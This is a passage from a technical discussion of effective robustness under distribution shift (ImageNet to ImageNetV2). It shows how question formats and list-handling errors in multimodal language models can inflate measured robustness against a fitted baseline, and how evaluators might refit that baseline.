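effective robustness = acc_shift − logit⁻¹(β₁ × logit(acc_orig) + β₀)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and β₁ and β₀ are the slope and intercept of the line fitted to ordinary classifiers. A different question format moves a model's accuracy on both sets, and the line stays where it was.

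Suppose the new format adds δ_orig to the logit of a model's accuracy on the original set and δ_shift on the shift set. A model that was exactly on the line remains there only if

δ_shift = β₁ × δ_orig

A question format doesn't guarantee this, but it can happen. The best classifier that Recht and colleagues tested is almost exactly on the line for ImageNetV2. By the earlier rough estimate, 26 random options would raise its scores to 98.5% on ImageNet and 96.9% on ImageNetV2. It would then have almost 8 points of effective robustness under the straight-line fit, but almost none under a logit line that agrees with the straight one at 60% and 80%. This conclusion depends too much on the shape of the curve to be worth much, and no classifier used for the fit had an accuracy near 98%.

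Full-list questions keep the candidates the same but add errors in handling the list, which also distort the result. In the EPFL evaluation, OpenCLIP H is 4.8 points above the straight line for ImageNetV2. If a language model passed on only 75% of OpenCLIP H's answers correctly, as in the earlier example, the scores would be 63.3% on ImageNet and 58.7% on ImageNetV2, or 8.7 points above the line. These errors would make the classifier appear more robust, because a model on the line with 63% on ImageNet would lose far more than 4.6 points on ImageNetV2.

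A similar effect may influence real scores. Llama 3.2 is the least accurate of the nine EPFL models on ImageNet and has the highest effective robustness measured against this line, at 13.8 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-4o.

Even in the original format, the line may not suit these models. Taori and colleagues warned that for other shifts the baseline might depend on more than standard accuracy, for instance on a model's architecture. Differences in training data also complicate the comparison. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr images, and reaches contradictory conclusions depending on which dataset supplies the original test set. It therefore predicts accuracy under the shift from accuracy on both test sets. This method requires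 a test set resembling each model's training data, which an evaluator can hardly build for a commercial model whose data is secret.

For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can refit the line without rerunning the ordinary classifiers, by taking the class scores they have already produced, keeping only those for the names offered in each question, and recomputing accuracy on both sets. For full-list questions, the evaluator needs to measure separately how often the model mishandles the list, since ordinary classifiers never make this error.
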